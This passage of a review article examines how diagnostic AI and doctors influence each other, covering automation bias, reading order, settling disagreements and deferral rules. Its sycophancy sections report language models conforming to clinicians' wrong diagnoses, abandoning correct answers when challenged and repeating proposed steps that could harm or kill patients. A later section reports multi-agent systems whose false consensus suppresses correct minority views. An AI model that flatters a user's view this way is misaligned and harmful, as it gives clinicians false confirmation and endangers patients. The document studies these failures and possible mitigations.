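Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Step-by-step reasoning also beat the brief answer by 7.2 points, with a margin of error from 0.3 to 14.2. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors.

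The last column doesn't support this. When the diagnosis and the explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step reasoning about as often as the brief answer (28 of 92 readings and 22 of 72, calculated from the percentages and group sizes). The brief answers also included two cases with a wrong diagnosis but a correct explanation, which radiologists followed only 25.0% of the time. Step-by-step reasoning produced no such cases, because the reasoning led to the diagnosis and was wrong whenever the diagnosis was.

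Part of the gain probably came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 15 when it answered briefly. Radiologists followed correct advice about 90% of the time, so one more correct answer could raise their accuracy by up to 4.5 points, more than half of the 7.2-point gain.

The reasoning may also have made correct advice more convincing. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right but its explanation was wrong, radiologists accepted 94.0% of the step-by-step answers and 81.2% of the brief ones. When the step-by-step reasoning was right too, they accepted slightly fewer, 90.8%. If they had been checking each step, they would presumably have accepted fewer of the answers with faulty reasoning, although these percentages come from different cases.

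Spitzer and colleagues tried to adjust for the better advice in two ways. In a regression that controlled for whether the diagnosis and explanation were right, radiologists still did better with step-by-step reasoning than with the brief answer. They may have caught more errors, but they may just as easily have accepted right advice more often. The second analysis included only cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. In these cases, radiologists were right in 89.6% of readings with brief answers, 95.8% with the list and 94.0% with reasoning, and the reasoning had no significant effect. GPT-4 was probably right in almost all of these cases, given how accurate the radiologists were, so the comparison can't show whether reasoning helps to catch errors.

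The experiment gives better evidence against the list of five diagnoses. Radiologists who saw it accepted GPT-4's first choice in 80.0% of the cases where both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong. The researchers suggest that a list of five seems complete, so the reader stops looking for a sixth. In the tumour dispute, a list without type 3 might discourage a less certain doctor from considering it.

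*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* tested the effect of reasoning more directly, because the same physicians answered before and after seeing it. When the model's response was biased, their second answers often stayed the same or got worse. Showing them the chain of thought before a third attempt did not reduce this effect. The estimate is very imprecise, as the margin of error for the odds ratio runs from about 7 to nearly 7,000.

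### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Some language models search a collection of documents and cite what they find, which should make their claims easier to check. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) describe CORA, a system of this kind that they built for dermatology using Meta's Llama-4 Scout. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions, first alone and then after seeing CORA's answer. They also judged whether each cited source supported CORA's answer, which the researchers told them to do regardless of whether they thought the answer was right.

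The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. The following table shows how they dealt with disagreements, depending on whether they thought at least one citation supported CORA.

| Situation | Supporting citation | No supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted CORA's answer | 76.9% | 34.0% |
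| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 34.8% | 92.0% |

The physicians resisted almost all of CORA's wrong answers when the citations did not appear to support them, but gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases when the citations did appear to support the wrong one. Citations were still a useful signal overall, because CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters saw support and on 65.8% of the others.

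The study did not randomly assign citations that did or did not support the answer. Physicians who already found CORA's answer convincing may have read the source more generously, so being persuaded may partly explain why they thought it supported the answer. Either way, physicians misjudged some sources even though they could read them.

### Wrong advice to trained physicians

In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned a randomised trial to test whether training in the use of AI protects doctors from being misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 physicians, all from Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that covered the critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, an older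 OpenAI model. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

Physicians offered error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered the faulty set scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. If the errors did no harm in the other three cases, the loss in the affected cases was about twice that, or 28 points. For the top diagnosis alone, the adjusted difference was 18.3 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the participants consulted the recommendations, although doing so was optional.

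The researchers attribute the whole difference to automation bias, but the physicians with faulty advice also went without three correct recommendations, and they might have got some of those cases wrong by themselves. The trial shows that wrong advice leads to worse diagnoses than right advice. Because there was no group without AI, we can't tell how much worse wrong advice is than no advice. We also can't tell whether the training helped, because everyone had taken the course.

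Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, addressed the first problem by comparing consultations with and without visible AI suggestions. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. The assistant, based on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, ran in every consultation, but the doctors could see it in only some of them.

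When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of the consultations where they could see its suggestions and in 38.8% of those where they could not. Doctors who saw no suggestions made the same mistakes independently, perhaps because the cases were deliberately difficult, so the 55.8% alone would greatly exaggerate over-reliance. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant, but the assistant's overall benefit was. The right diagnosis was among the doctors' top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant, compared with 62.3% without it. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

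*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a later attempt to protect doctors with information about accuracy. According to its abstract, 72 physicians with AI training could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, again with deliberate errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light based on ratings by three language models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others.

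The traffic light is more like a second opinion than an explanation, since it shows the doctor whether other models rate the answer as sound. It probably works best on errors that the other models don't share. The researchers inserted the errors they tested by hand, but all four models might share a mistake that ChatGPT makes on its own.

### Lay people and doctors judging skin images

Fluent text may itself increase automation bias, because it can sound more certain than the model's accuracy justifies. Sánchez considers this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. An experiment led by Orson Xu and published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 offers some evidence. It compared several kinds of explanation for skin diagnoses, including ones written by language models. The nearly 800 participants ranged from lay people to primary care doctors.

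In a study described in HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, lay people judged whether moles were cancerous. All the explanations made them more accurate, largely because they deferred to the AI. When the AI was right, written explanations brought the largest improvement, about 13%, according to Xu in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from his own department, Columbia DBMI. But lay people trusted these written explanations whether they were right or wrong, and even found vague or generic ones more convincing, according to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. A vague explanation is also harder to check because it contains fewer claims that could be false.

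The doctors did best when they saw the prediction without any explanation. MIT IMES reports that wrong advice did not mislead them, while Columbia DBMI more cautiously describes an effect that shrinks sharply with clinical training but does not disappear. Expertise may not be the only reason the doctors and lay people differed, because the doctors had a different task, listing possible diagnoses for skin conditions.

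This result seems to conflict with the radiology experiment, in which doctors did best with step-by-step reasoning, but the format in that experiment also changed how often GPT-4 was right. Neither study gives a pathologist much reason to expect a paragraph of reasoning to reveal an error that the answer "type 1" alone would not.

### What happens when the doctor's opinion comes first

Doctors can also influence the model. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user's stated view whether or not it is correct. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, add a related term, content steering, for when a model includes a clinician's diagnoses or proposed tests in its own analysis more than it would have done alone. Content steering is harder to notice than sycophantic agreement, which is visible in the conversation,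 because the result looks like an independent opinion.

The researchers adapted 61 case records that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between January 2024 and January 2026. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-80B and LLaMA-3.3-70B. Several have settings for how much the model reasons before it answers, which made 21 variants in all. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since, so the results are more useful for showing the range of possible behaviour than for ranking the models.

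Each variant analysed each case 20 times under three conditions. In the first, it received only the case. In the second, it also received an expert's list of possible diagnoses, which included the right one, and the expert's proposed next steps. In the third, the clinician's list omitted the right diagnosis, and the next steps were typical of what an inexperienced clinician might suggest. The model was prompted to analyse the case itself and not to mimic the clinician.

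The models' answers nevertheless moved closer to the clinician's. The share of analyses with at least three diagnoses in common with the expert's list rose from 65.8% to 93.5%, and for next steps it rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. The shift was larger when the researchers gave GPT-4o notes that real clinicians had written in an earlier trial.

Expert input made every variant more likely to include the right diagnosis, by 20.4 percentage points on average. But the right diagnosis was on the list the model had just read, so a model that simply copied the list would also have improved. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate copying from better reasoning.

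The misleading list is the cleaner test. With it, the models included the right diagnosis 5.4 points less often on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 14 of the 21 variants.

| Variant | Change after misleading input |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −29.8 points |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | −17.2 points |
| Qwen3-80B without reasoning | −11.7 points |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | −10.4 points |
| Qwen3-80B with reasoning | −3.9 points |
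| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | +0.2 points |

In this condition, the clinician failed to mention the right diagnosis, but nobody argued against it. GPT-4o then left it out of nearly 30 more analyses in every 100. In the tumour dispute, a doctor who asks for a second opinion and lists only types 1 and 2 could make the model less likely to suggest type 3.

Input from other sources can have similar effects. In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?*, referral notes improved the models' accuracy, but the models often relied too heavily on notes that were incomplete or misleading. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* simulated patients who voiced biased beliefs about their illness, and the diagnostic accuracy of all six models fell markedly. The biased beliefs caused the drop, since ordinary conversations changed accuracy by no more than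 six points.

### When the doctor argues with the model

Lopez and colleagues also simulated disagreements between models and a clinician. They asked each model to choose one diagnosis from its list. The simulated clinician then argued for the right diagnosis if the model had chosen a wrong one, and for a plausible wrong diagnosis if the model had chosen the right one. The researchers define a model's corrigibility as the share of its wrong answers that it then corrected, and its susceptibility as the share of its right answers that it gave up.

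The first two columns of the table give their results for some of the models. Based on these results, the last column shows how many of the model's final answers would be right in 100 imaginary disputes where the doctor is right in 50 and the model in the other 50.

| Model | Switched when the doctor was right | Switched when the doctor was wrong | Right after 100 disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 100.0% | 99.6% | 50 |
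| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% | 52 |
| Qwen3-80B without reasoning | 93.5% | 74.6% | 59 |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 70 |
| GPT-5 with the most reasoning | 26.3% | 6.2% | 60 |
| Qwen3-80B with reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% | 53 |

Lopez and colleagues describe the first three models as conformist. A second opinion is valuable because it can differ from the first, but these models hardly ever disagreed once the doctor had given a diagnosis. GPT-4o would switch to the doctor's diagnosis in 98 or 99 of the 100 disputes, although the doctor would be right in only 50 of the 100. A doctor who tells GPT-4o "I think this is type 3" and gets the reply "type 3" therefore has no more evidence than before, though the reply may feel like confirmation.

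The researchers call models at the other extreme dogmatic. GPT-5 with the most reasoning would switch in only 16 of the 100 disputes, and the doctor would be right in 13 of those, so its agreement is informative. It would keep its diagnosis in the other 84, including 37 (44%) in which the doctor had argued for the right one. The doctor can't correct such a model by pointing out the dead tissue, and its refusal to switch is weak evidence about who is right.

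GPT-5 without reasoning does best in this example because it distinguishes most clearly between good and bad arguments. This result assumes that the doctor is right in half of the disputes. If the doctor were right in only 10 of the 100, GPT-5 with the most reasoning would end up right in 87 and the version without reasoning in about 58, because a model that is usually right does better when it changes its answer less often.

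Almost all the variants switched less often when the clinician proposed an implausible diagnosis, but GPT-4o still gave up a right answer in 78.5% of cases for diagnoses that no expert would have listed. Giving reasons had opposite effects in different models. GPT-5 without reasoning abandoned a right diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the clinician gave reasons for the wrong one, and in 16.5% when the clinician only asserted it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 42.9% with reasons and 73.9% without. The researchers suggest that Claude may treat a bare assertion as an authoritative judgement, but they didn't test this.

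The arguments in this experiment were short and well written, and the model's original list always contained the right diagnosis. In practice, objections are often less tidy, and the right diagnosis may be on neither side's list.

### Repeating harmful steps

The misleading input also contained 246 proposed next steps that could harm the patient, for example by delaying a necessary treatment. Clinicians rated the possible harm on a World Health Organization scale. The table shows how many of these steps appeared in at least one of a model's 20 analyses.

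| Model | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 91.5% | 90.9% | 82.0% | 77.8% |
| GPT-4o | 89.8% | 87.9% | 90.2% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 59.3% | 48.5% | 37.7% | 25.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | 39.0% | 34.3% | 31.1% | 11.1% |

These figures are less alarming than they look because they count a step even if it appeared only once in 20 attempts, and some of the steps would have appeared without the clinician's input. Lopez and colleagues therefore also measured how much each model's overlap with the harmful steps increased after the model read them. The increase was 34.2 percentage points for GPT-4o and at most about half a point for the Gemini 3 Pro variants, so the Gemini variants would apparently have proposed most of their harmful steps without the clinician's input.

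### Reducing the doctor's influence

More reasoning before the answer made GPT-5 and Qwen3 less sensitive to misleading input, but also harder to correct. It did not consistently change how much misleading input hurt the Claude and Gemini 3 Pro models.

Another measure is to run the model 20 times and keep only the next steps that appear in more than half of the runs. Averaged over all the variants, this reduced the share of potentially fatal steps that the model repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%, and the share of steps that could cause severe harm from 41.0% to 9.7%. It kept 73.1% of the expert's helpful steps. A doctor would see a smaller reduction, because the starting figures count steps that appeared in any of the 20 runs, and a doctor normally sees only one run. The filter also doesn't remove errors that a model makes in most runs, and GPT-4o repeated 29.6% of the potentially fatal steps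 that often.

The simplest measure was to add a statement before the clinician's notes saying that the clinician was not confident in this reasoning. The researchers tested this with GPT-5 (without reasoning), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They also tested a statement that the clinician was inexperienced, and a combination of the two. With misleading notes and no warning, GPT-5 included the right diagnosis in 65.1% of its analyses, compared with 75.5% when it worked alone. Each of the three warnings closed this gap, and none reduced the benefit of expert notes. A hospital could therefore add the statement to every case, including those where a doctor has confidently overlooked type 3 and would not think to express doubt.

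The warnings did less to improve the top-ranked diagnosis. When the notes were misleading, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash ranked the correct diagnosis first about as rarely with a warning as without one. The warnings also did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating potentially fatal steps. Without a warning, 40.7% of these steps appeared in at least one of its analyses, compared with between 37.0% and 51.9% with a warning.

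## Settling a disagreement about a patient

After reading the model's explanation, and perhaps challenging it, the doctor may still think the tumour is type 3. Someone then has to choose which diagnosis will guide treatment. How much the model's answer should count depends on how accurate the model and the doctor are, and on how often they make the same mistakes.

### The chance that the model is right

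Suppose every tumour is either type 1 or type 3. The model is right for 92% of patients and the expert for 90%. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, because there are only two types. If their errors are independent, only the model is right in 9.2% of cases (0.92 × 0.10) and only the expert in 7.2% (0.08 × 0.90). They therefore disagree in 16.4% of cases, and the model is right in 56% of those.

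If the model's and the expert's errors overlap so much that they disagree in only 6% of cases, the model is right in 67% of the disputes. But in another 6% of all cases both are wrong in the same way, so no disagreement reveals the error. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in only 0.8% of cases.

| Out of 1,000 patients | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 828 | 880 |
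| Only the model right | 92 | 40 |
| Only the expert right | 72 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 8 | 60 |

If the model's accuracy is m, the expert's is e and they disagree in a share d of cases, the model is right in (d + m − e) / (2d) of the disputes. A hospital that always sided with the model would get 920 diagnoses right in either column, the same as using the model alone. An arbiter who settled every dispute correctly would raise this to 992 if the errors were independent, but only to 940 if they overlapped.

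These averages can also hide how much the model's accuracy differs between the two possible disputes. Suppose type 3 makes up 10% of tumours, and the model recognises 97% of type 1 tumours but only 47% of type 3, for 92% overall. The expert recognises 90% of each, and their errors are independent within each type. The model is then right in 65% of the cases it classifies as type 1 and the expert classifies as type 3, but in only 16% of cases where the classifications are reversed. It is usually right in the first situation, despite missing more than half of all type 3 tumours, because type 3 is so rare that most of the disputed tumours are type 1.

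People don't seem to handle such lopsided models well. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* reports an experiment in which 46 lay participants decided whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. One model had learned from equal numbers of each disease, and the other mostly from dengue cases. The researchers showed 30 right and 30 wrong predictions from each, so the two models seemed equally accurate. When participants were wrong at first and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 55% of the time with the balanced model but only 12% with the unbalanced one. Apparently they noticed the unbalanced model's bias towards dengue and discounted even its correct advice.

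Yet as participants kept using the unbalanced model, they also became more likely to choose dengue before seeing its advice. If doctors react similarly, their first opinion is not fully independent of a model they have used for months. But the participants were not clinicians, and half of the advice they saw was wrong, which would be unusual in a hospital.

### How much the errors overlap in practice

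Studies measure disagreement more often than shared errors. In *CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026), 501 radiologists and trainees from 71 countries interpreted chest radiographs, and many of the images had at least two readers. The researchers compared disagreement among these readers with disagreement involving the AI models GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and MedGemma 1.5.

| Finding | Human and human | AI and human | AI and AI |
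|---|---|---|---|
| All findings | 31.8% | 32.3% | 33.8% |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 30.8% | 38.4% | 52.9% |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 37.6% | 34.0% | 20.9% |
| No finding | 26.4% | 44.1% | 24.4% |

Overall, an AI model disagreed with radiologists about as often as radiologists disagreed with each other. However, the two rates came from different sets of images, and the human readers could open the original report after about two minutes, which may have made their answers more alike. The figures also depend on how one counts disagreement. In a larger analysis of the same data set, agreement on pneumothorax was nearly perfect (0.92 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement), which is hard to reconcile with 37.6% disagreement. The table is therefore more useful for comparing pairs of readers than for estimating how many patients a hospital would have to discuss.

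Sharma and colleagues also trained a model to predict disagreement from the image, so that a hospital could send difficult cases to a more experienced reader. On average, it predicted 36.0% disagreement among human readers, close to the observed 31.8%. But it predicted the most disagreement for "no finding", where the readers disagreed least, so it isn't clear that it can pick out the difficult images.

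To measure how often a doctor and a model are wrong about the same patients, researchers need the unaided doctor's answer, the model's answer and the reference standard for each patient. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that every hospital audit shared errors this way before adopting a language model. They know of no published results of this kind from a hospital's own cases, so they illustrate the audit with invented numbers. In their example of 1,000 cases, only the doctor is wrong in 8.0%, only the model in 6.0% and both in 1.5%. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, so shared errors are 2.1 times as common as they would be by chance.

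They suggest that a hospital might reject a model if this ratio is above 1.2. But they calculate that a clinician and a model with independent errors would pass this test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and in 60% of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals have 20,000 suitable cases with confirmed diagnoses, so most audits would be inconclusive.

Indirect evidence suggests that doctors' and models' errors partly overlap. Amoei and colleagues cite a mammography study in which lesions that were hard for radiologists were also hard for AI. They also cite a comparison by Zöller and colleagues on 2,133 written cases, in which physicians' errors differed more from language models' errors than the models' errors differed from one another. Most pairs of doctor and model probably fall somewhere between the two columns of the first table.

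### From two diagnoses to one

In a sensible procedure, the doctor first records a diagnosis, the findings behind it and how sure they are. The program then reveals the answer the model computed from the case alone. Amoei and colleagues recommend recording the doctor's judgement first in every case, because nobody can tell in advance which cases will be disputed.

If the doctor's and the model's diagnoses differ, the doctor compares the findings behind them. This comparison should end in a question that new evidence can answer, such as whether the tumour has a mutation found only in type 3.

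A further test or a third reader can then provide that evidence. How much it helps depends on its accuracy and on whether it tends to repeat an earlier mistake. In the example with independent errors, the expert's diagnosis of type 3 has a 44% chance of being right when the model's diagnosis is type 1. The table shows how this chance changes if the new evidence also points to type 3.

| Evidence for type 3 | Probability of type 3 |
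|---|---|
| None beyond the expert's opinion | 44% |
| A laboratory test that is right 98% of the time | 97% |
| A third reader who is right 90% of the time, with independent errors | 88% |
| A third reader who finds 90% of type 3 tumours but repeats half of the expert's errors | 58% |

A colleague who trained in the same department and already knows the expert's opinion may be closer to the last row than to the one above it. The third reader should therefore give their own diagnosis before seeing the other two. Amoei and colleagues also want disagreements to go to an independent second clinician, because routinely deferring to either side would erode the independence that makes a second opinion useful.

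When treatment can't wait for more evidence, the doctor has to consider the harm of each possible mistake as well as the probability of each diagnosis. If treating a type 3 tumour as type 1 would be five times as harmful as the reverse, it makes sense to treat for type 3 whenever its probability is above one in six. Acting on the expert's diagnosis of type 3 would be reasonable here even though the model is more likely to be right.

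Finally, the doctor records both original diagnoses, the model's version, the new evidence, and who made the decision and why. If the record contains only the final diagnosis, the hospital can't later work out how often each side was right in disputes, or in which direction they usually disagreed.

### Who gives the first opinion

In serial reading, the doctor gives an opinion before consulting the model. In concurrent reading, the doctor sees the model's suggestions from the start. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* compares the two using 82 difficult hormone-related cases and PULSE, a language model system that searches the medical literature.

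| Doctors | Final first-choice diagnosis right | Correlation with PULSE's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Serial: 5 junior specialists | 47.6% to 56.1% | 0.72 to 0.88 |
| Concurrent: 3 junior specialists | 45.1% to 59.8% | 0.29 to 0.60 |
| Concurrent: 3 residents | 48.8% to 62.2% | 0.39 to 0.75 |

Both orders seemed to help, since junior specialists working alone averaged 34.6% and residents 23.4%. PULSE alone was right in 57.3% of cases, more than any of the five doctors who read serially.

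The serial readers, who committed to a diagnosis first, gave final answers closer to PULSE's than the concurrent readers did. PULSE was wrong in 42.7% of the cases. Each serial reader and PULSE were both wrong in at least 39.0% of all cases, so each serial reader was right where PULSE was wrong in at most about 4%. For the concurrent readers, that figure ranged from 3.7% to 17.1%, but they were also more often wrong where PULSE was right. Recording a first opinion preserves it for comparison but doesn't make the doctor stick to it. The groups were small and made up of different doctors, so the contrast may reflect the doctors more than the reading order.

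In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomised 70 American physicians to consult a customised GPT-4 before or after assessing up to six written cases themselves. Scores, which covered the quality of their reasoning and next steps as well as the diagnosis, averaged 85% for physicians who consulted the AI before and 82% for those who consulted it after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The second group had scored 75% before they saw the AI's assessment, although some of their later gain may have come from a second look at the case.

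For the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians scored 8.9 percentage points higher when the AI's opinion came first than when it came second. This favours concurrent reading if the AI is usually right. Here it was, averaging at least 87% on its own. The result doesn't show which order is better for catching errors. When the AI gave the second opinion, the score for these decisions rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

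The trial also found that a language model asked for a second opinion often repeated the physician's diagnoses. Physicians who went first pasted their answers into the program along with the case. The model's instructions were to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but in a sample of cases its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the model went first, its list matched all three diagnoses from a physician working separately only 3% of the time. This fits the finding described earlier that models tend to shift towards agreeing with the clinician. A hospital can avoid this problem by running the model on the case alone and hiding the result until the doctor has committed to a diagnosis.

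No reading order guarantees that the team does better than the model alone. In their meta-analysis, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly found that clinicians with a language model did not always outperform the model by itself.

### The safety net in German breast screening

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that radiologists at 12 German sites used to settle disagreements. In the German programme, two radiologists read every mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference to decide whether to recall the woman for further tests.

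In this study, known as PRAIM, an AI system called Vara MG sorted the examinations into three groups. It labeled those it rated clearly unsuspicious as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. It had a safety net for those it rated highly suspicious. The radiologist first read the images without help, and if they found nothing suspicious, the program displayed an alert and marked the suspicious region. The radiologist then had to review their decision and accept or reject the alert. The program made no suggestion for the remaining examinations.

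In the examinations of 260,739 women, at least one radiologist used the system. The safety net rated 3,959 of these examinations as highly suspicious and showed an alert for 2,233 of them. In the rest of the 3,959, the radiologist had presumably already found the examination suspicious. The opposite disagreement arose when a consensus conference discussed an examination that the AI had labelled "normal".

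| | AI suspicious, radiologist not | AI "normal", sent to conference anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 2,233 | 8,032 |
| Alerts accepted | 1,077 | does not apply |
| Women recalled | 541 | 1,905 |
| Cancers found | 204 | 20 |

About one in 11 alerts led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with one in 400 conferences on "normal" examinations. The direction of the disagreement mattered a great deal, as in the example with rare type 3 tumours. Still, always trusting the label "normal" would have meant missing those 20 cancers.

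Radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, but this count doesn't show how many of the rejections were mistakes, because women who aren't recalled have no further tests at that point. Without the safety net, the other radiologist might still have found some of the 204 cancers. Safety net examinations also took longer to read, with a median of 99 seconds, compared with 16 seconds for those labelled "normal" and 30 for the rest.

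After adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, and they recalled slightly fewer women when they used it. Much of the increase came from ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread into the surrounding tissue. The increase in invasive cancers was smaller and not statistically significant. The study was observational, and radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI, so the adjustment may not have removed every difference between the groups. Some of the authors are affiliated with Vara, which makes the system.

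### Disputes over brain tumours

In the brain tumour series by Capper and colleagues, disagreements between pathologists and the DNA methylation classifier led to further tests instead of a conference. The classifier's tumour class prevailed in 129 of 139 disagreements (93%), far above the 56% and 67% in the two-type example.

The classifier's minimum probability of 0.9 also kept weak guesses from starting disputes. In the ten disputes that remained unresolved, the pathologist's diagnosis stood. This default gives the patient a working diagnosis that may still be wrong, so the record should include the unresolved dispute.

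A hospital can't assume it will see the same 93%, because the series contained unusually many difficult tumours. The World Health Organization's 2021 classification has also changed how disputes can be settled. It defines some tumour types partly by methylation, and for these, even a very experienced pathologist may not be able to settle a dispute by looking at the slide again.

The pathologist can still have good reason to doubt the classifier. The laboratory may have mixed up two samples, or the sample may have contained mostly healthy tissue. Running the classifier again on the same data would repeat the error, but a new sample or a test for a characteristic mutation could reveal it.

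### Deciding which cases the model may handle

A deferral rule determines for each case whether the model's answer stands or a doctor has to judge. Ideally, it selects whichever of them is more likely to be right about that patient. Since nobody knows these probabilities exactly, most rules use the model's confidence instead.

In the prospective test of Hetairos, the brain tumour model discussed earlier, such a rule could have cut the number of wrong diagnoses from 55 to 13 out of 210. This assumes that the hospital accepted the model's high-confidence answers and ran a perfectly accurate molecular test on the other tumours. But if pathologists also stopped reading the high-confidence cases, they couldn't disagree with the model on the 13 it got wrong.

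Eisemann and colleagues calculated the effect of a similar rule on their screening data. If no radiologist had read the examinations labelled "normal", the cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, compared with 17.6% when radiologists read everything. Recalls would have been 15.0% lower instead of 2.5%. Whether the reduction in recalls justifies the missed cancers depends partly on values.

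The AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar proposes a rule that also considers the doctor's confidence. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, his team found that an AI model outperformed 78% of 227 radiologists on chest radiographs. The team also found that showing radiologists the model's output did not improve their average accuracy, because they gave it too little weight. He suggests that the AI read the cases it is confident about and that clinicians read the rest, seeing its advice only when they are unsure. In the tumour dispute, a confident pathologist might then never see the model's answer. If the model was confident, the pathologist might never get to object. The rule avoids disagreements in which one side would make the other less accurate, but it also removes the chance to learn from them.

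A threshold that works in one hospital may fail in another. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial deployment of Google's mammography system at 12 sites, where the threshold had to be recalibrated because the cases differed too much from earlier ones.

Instead of either giving one answer or deferring, a model can show a prediction set, which contains every diagnosis it can't reasonably exclude. The usual method, conformal prediction, starts with n past cases that have confirmed diagnoses and were not used in training. For each case, the program calculates

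s = 1 − (probability the model gave to the true type)

It sorts these scores from lowest to highest. To make sets that contain the true type at least 90% of the time, it uses the score at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the limit q, where n is the number of past cases. With 99 past cases, q is the 90th score. For a new patient, the set contains every type whose probability is at least 1 − q.

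If q is 0.8, the set contains every type with a probability of 20% or more. Suppose the model gives 67% to type 1, 24% to type 3 and 9% to type 2. The set then contains types 1 and 3, so the model's answer is compatible with the doctor's diagnosis of type 3, and the next step is a test that distinguishes the two. If the model had given type 3 only 5%, the doctor's diagnosis would be outside the set, which is a stronger reason to look again.

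The 90% guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poorly calibrated, but only if new patients resemble the past cases. It is also an average over all patients. If type 3 makes up 10% of tumours, a model could include the right answer for 98% of type 1 patients and 18% of type 3 patients and still reach 90%. Developers can set a separate limit for each type if they have enough confirmed cases of each. Even then, the guarantee doesn't apply specifically to cases where a doctor disagrees with the model, because those cases are not a random sample of patients.

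### Why agreement among AI agents proves little

A hospital might also ask several AI agents to discuss the case, each acting as a different specialist. If they all conclude "type 1", how strongly this supports the model depends on how independent the agents are. Suppose three agents are each right 80% of the time when choosing between two types. A unanimous answer is right 98% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 80% of the time, the same as a single agent, if they always make the same mistakes.

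Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, examined 14,400 cases handled by six multi-agent systems. An automated auditor, which the researchers had compared with medical experts, checked the cases for ten kinds of failure. In 98.42% of cases, agents repeated their initial views during the discussion instead of re-examining the evidence. In 16.63%, an agent reported something that the text or image did not support, and later steps often built on it. The final answer gave too much weight to an agent's assigned role in 28.76% of cases, and an incorrect consensus suppressed a correct minority view in 5.11%.

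The 98.42% sounds worse than it is, because repeating a correct view does no harm. The auditor was also somewhat stricter than the experts, raising 48 false alarms in 400 validation cases, so the other rates may be too high as well. But the 5.11% matters for the tumour dispute. If one agent correctly argued for type 3 and the summary reported only the consensus on type 1, the doctor would miss the most useful part of the discussion. Such a system should show each agent's first answer and any remaining dissent.

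Using models from different companies may make their errors less alike, but it doesn't ensure that the errors are independent. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, the three AI models disagreed with each other about "no finding" 24.4% of the time and with radiologists 44.1% of the time. A hospital that took the models' agreement as confirmation would have missed how much more often they disagreed with radiologists. A laboratory test, or a second pathologist who hasn't seen the first diagnosis, is likely to add more than another AI agent.

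### Rules on override and independent review

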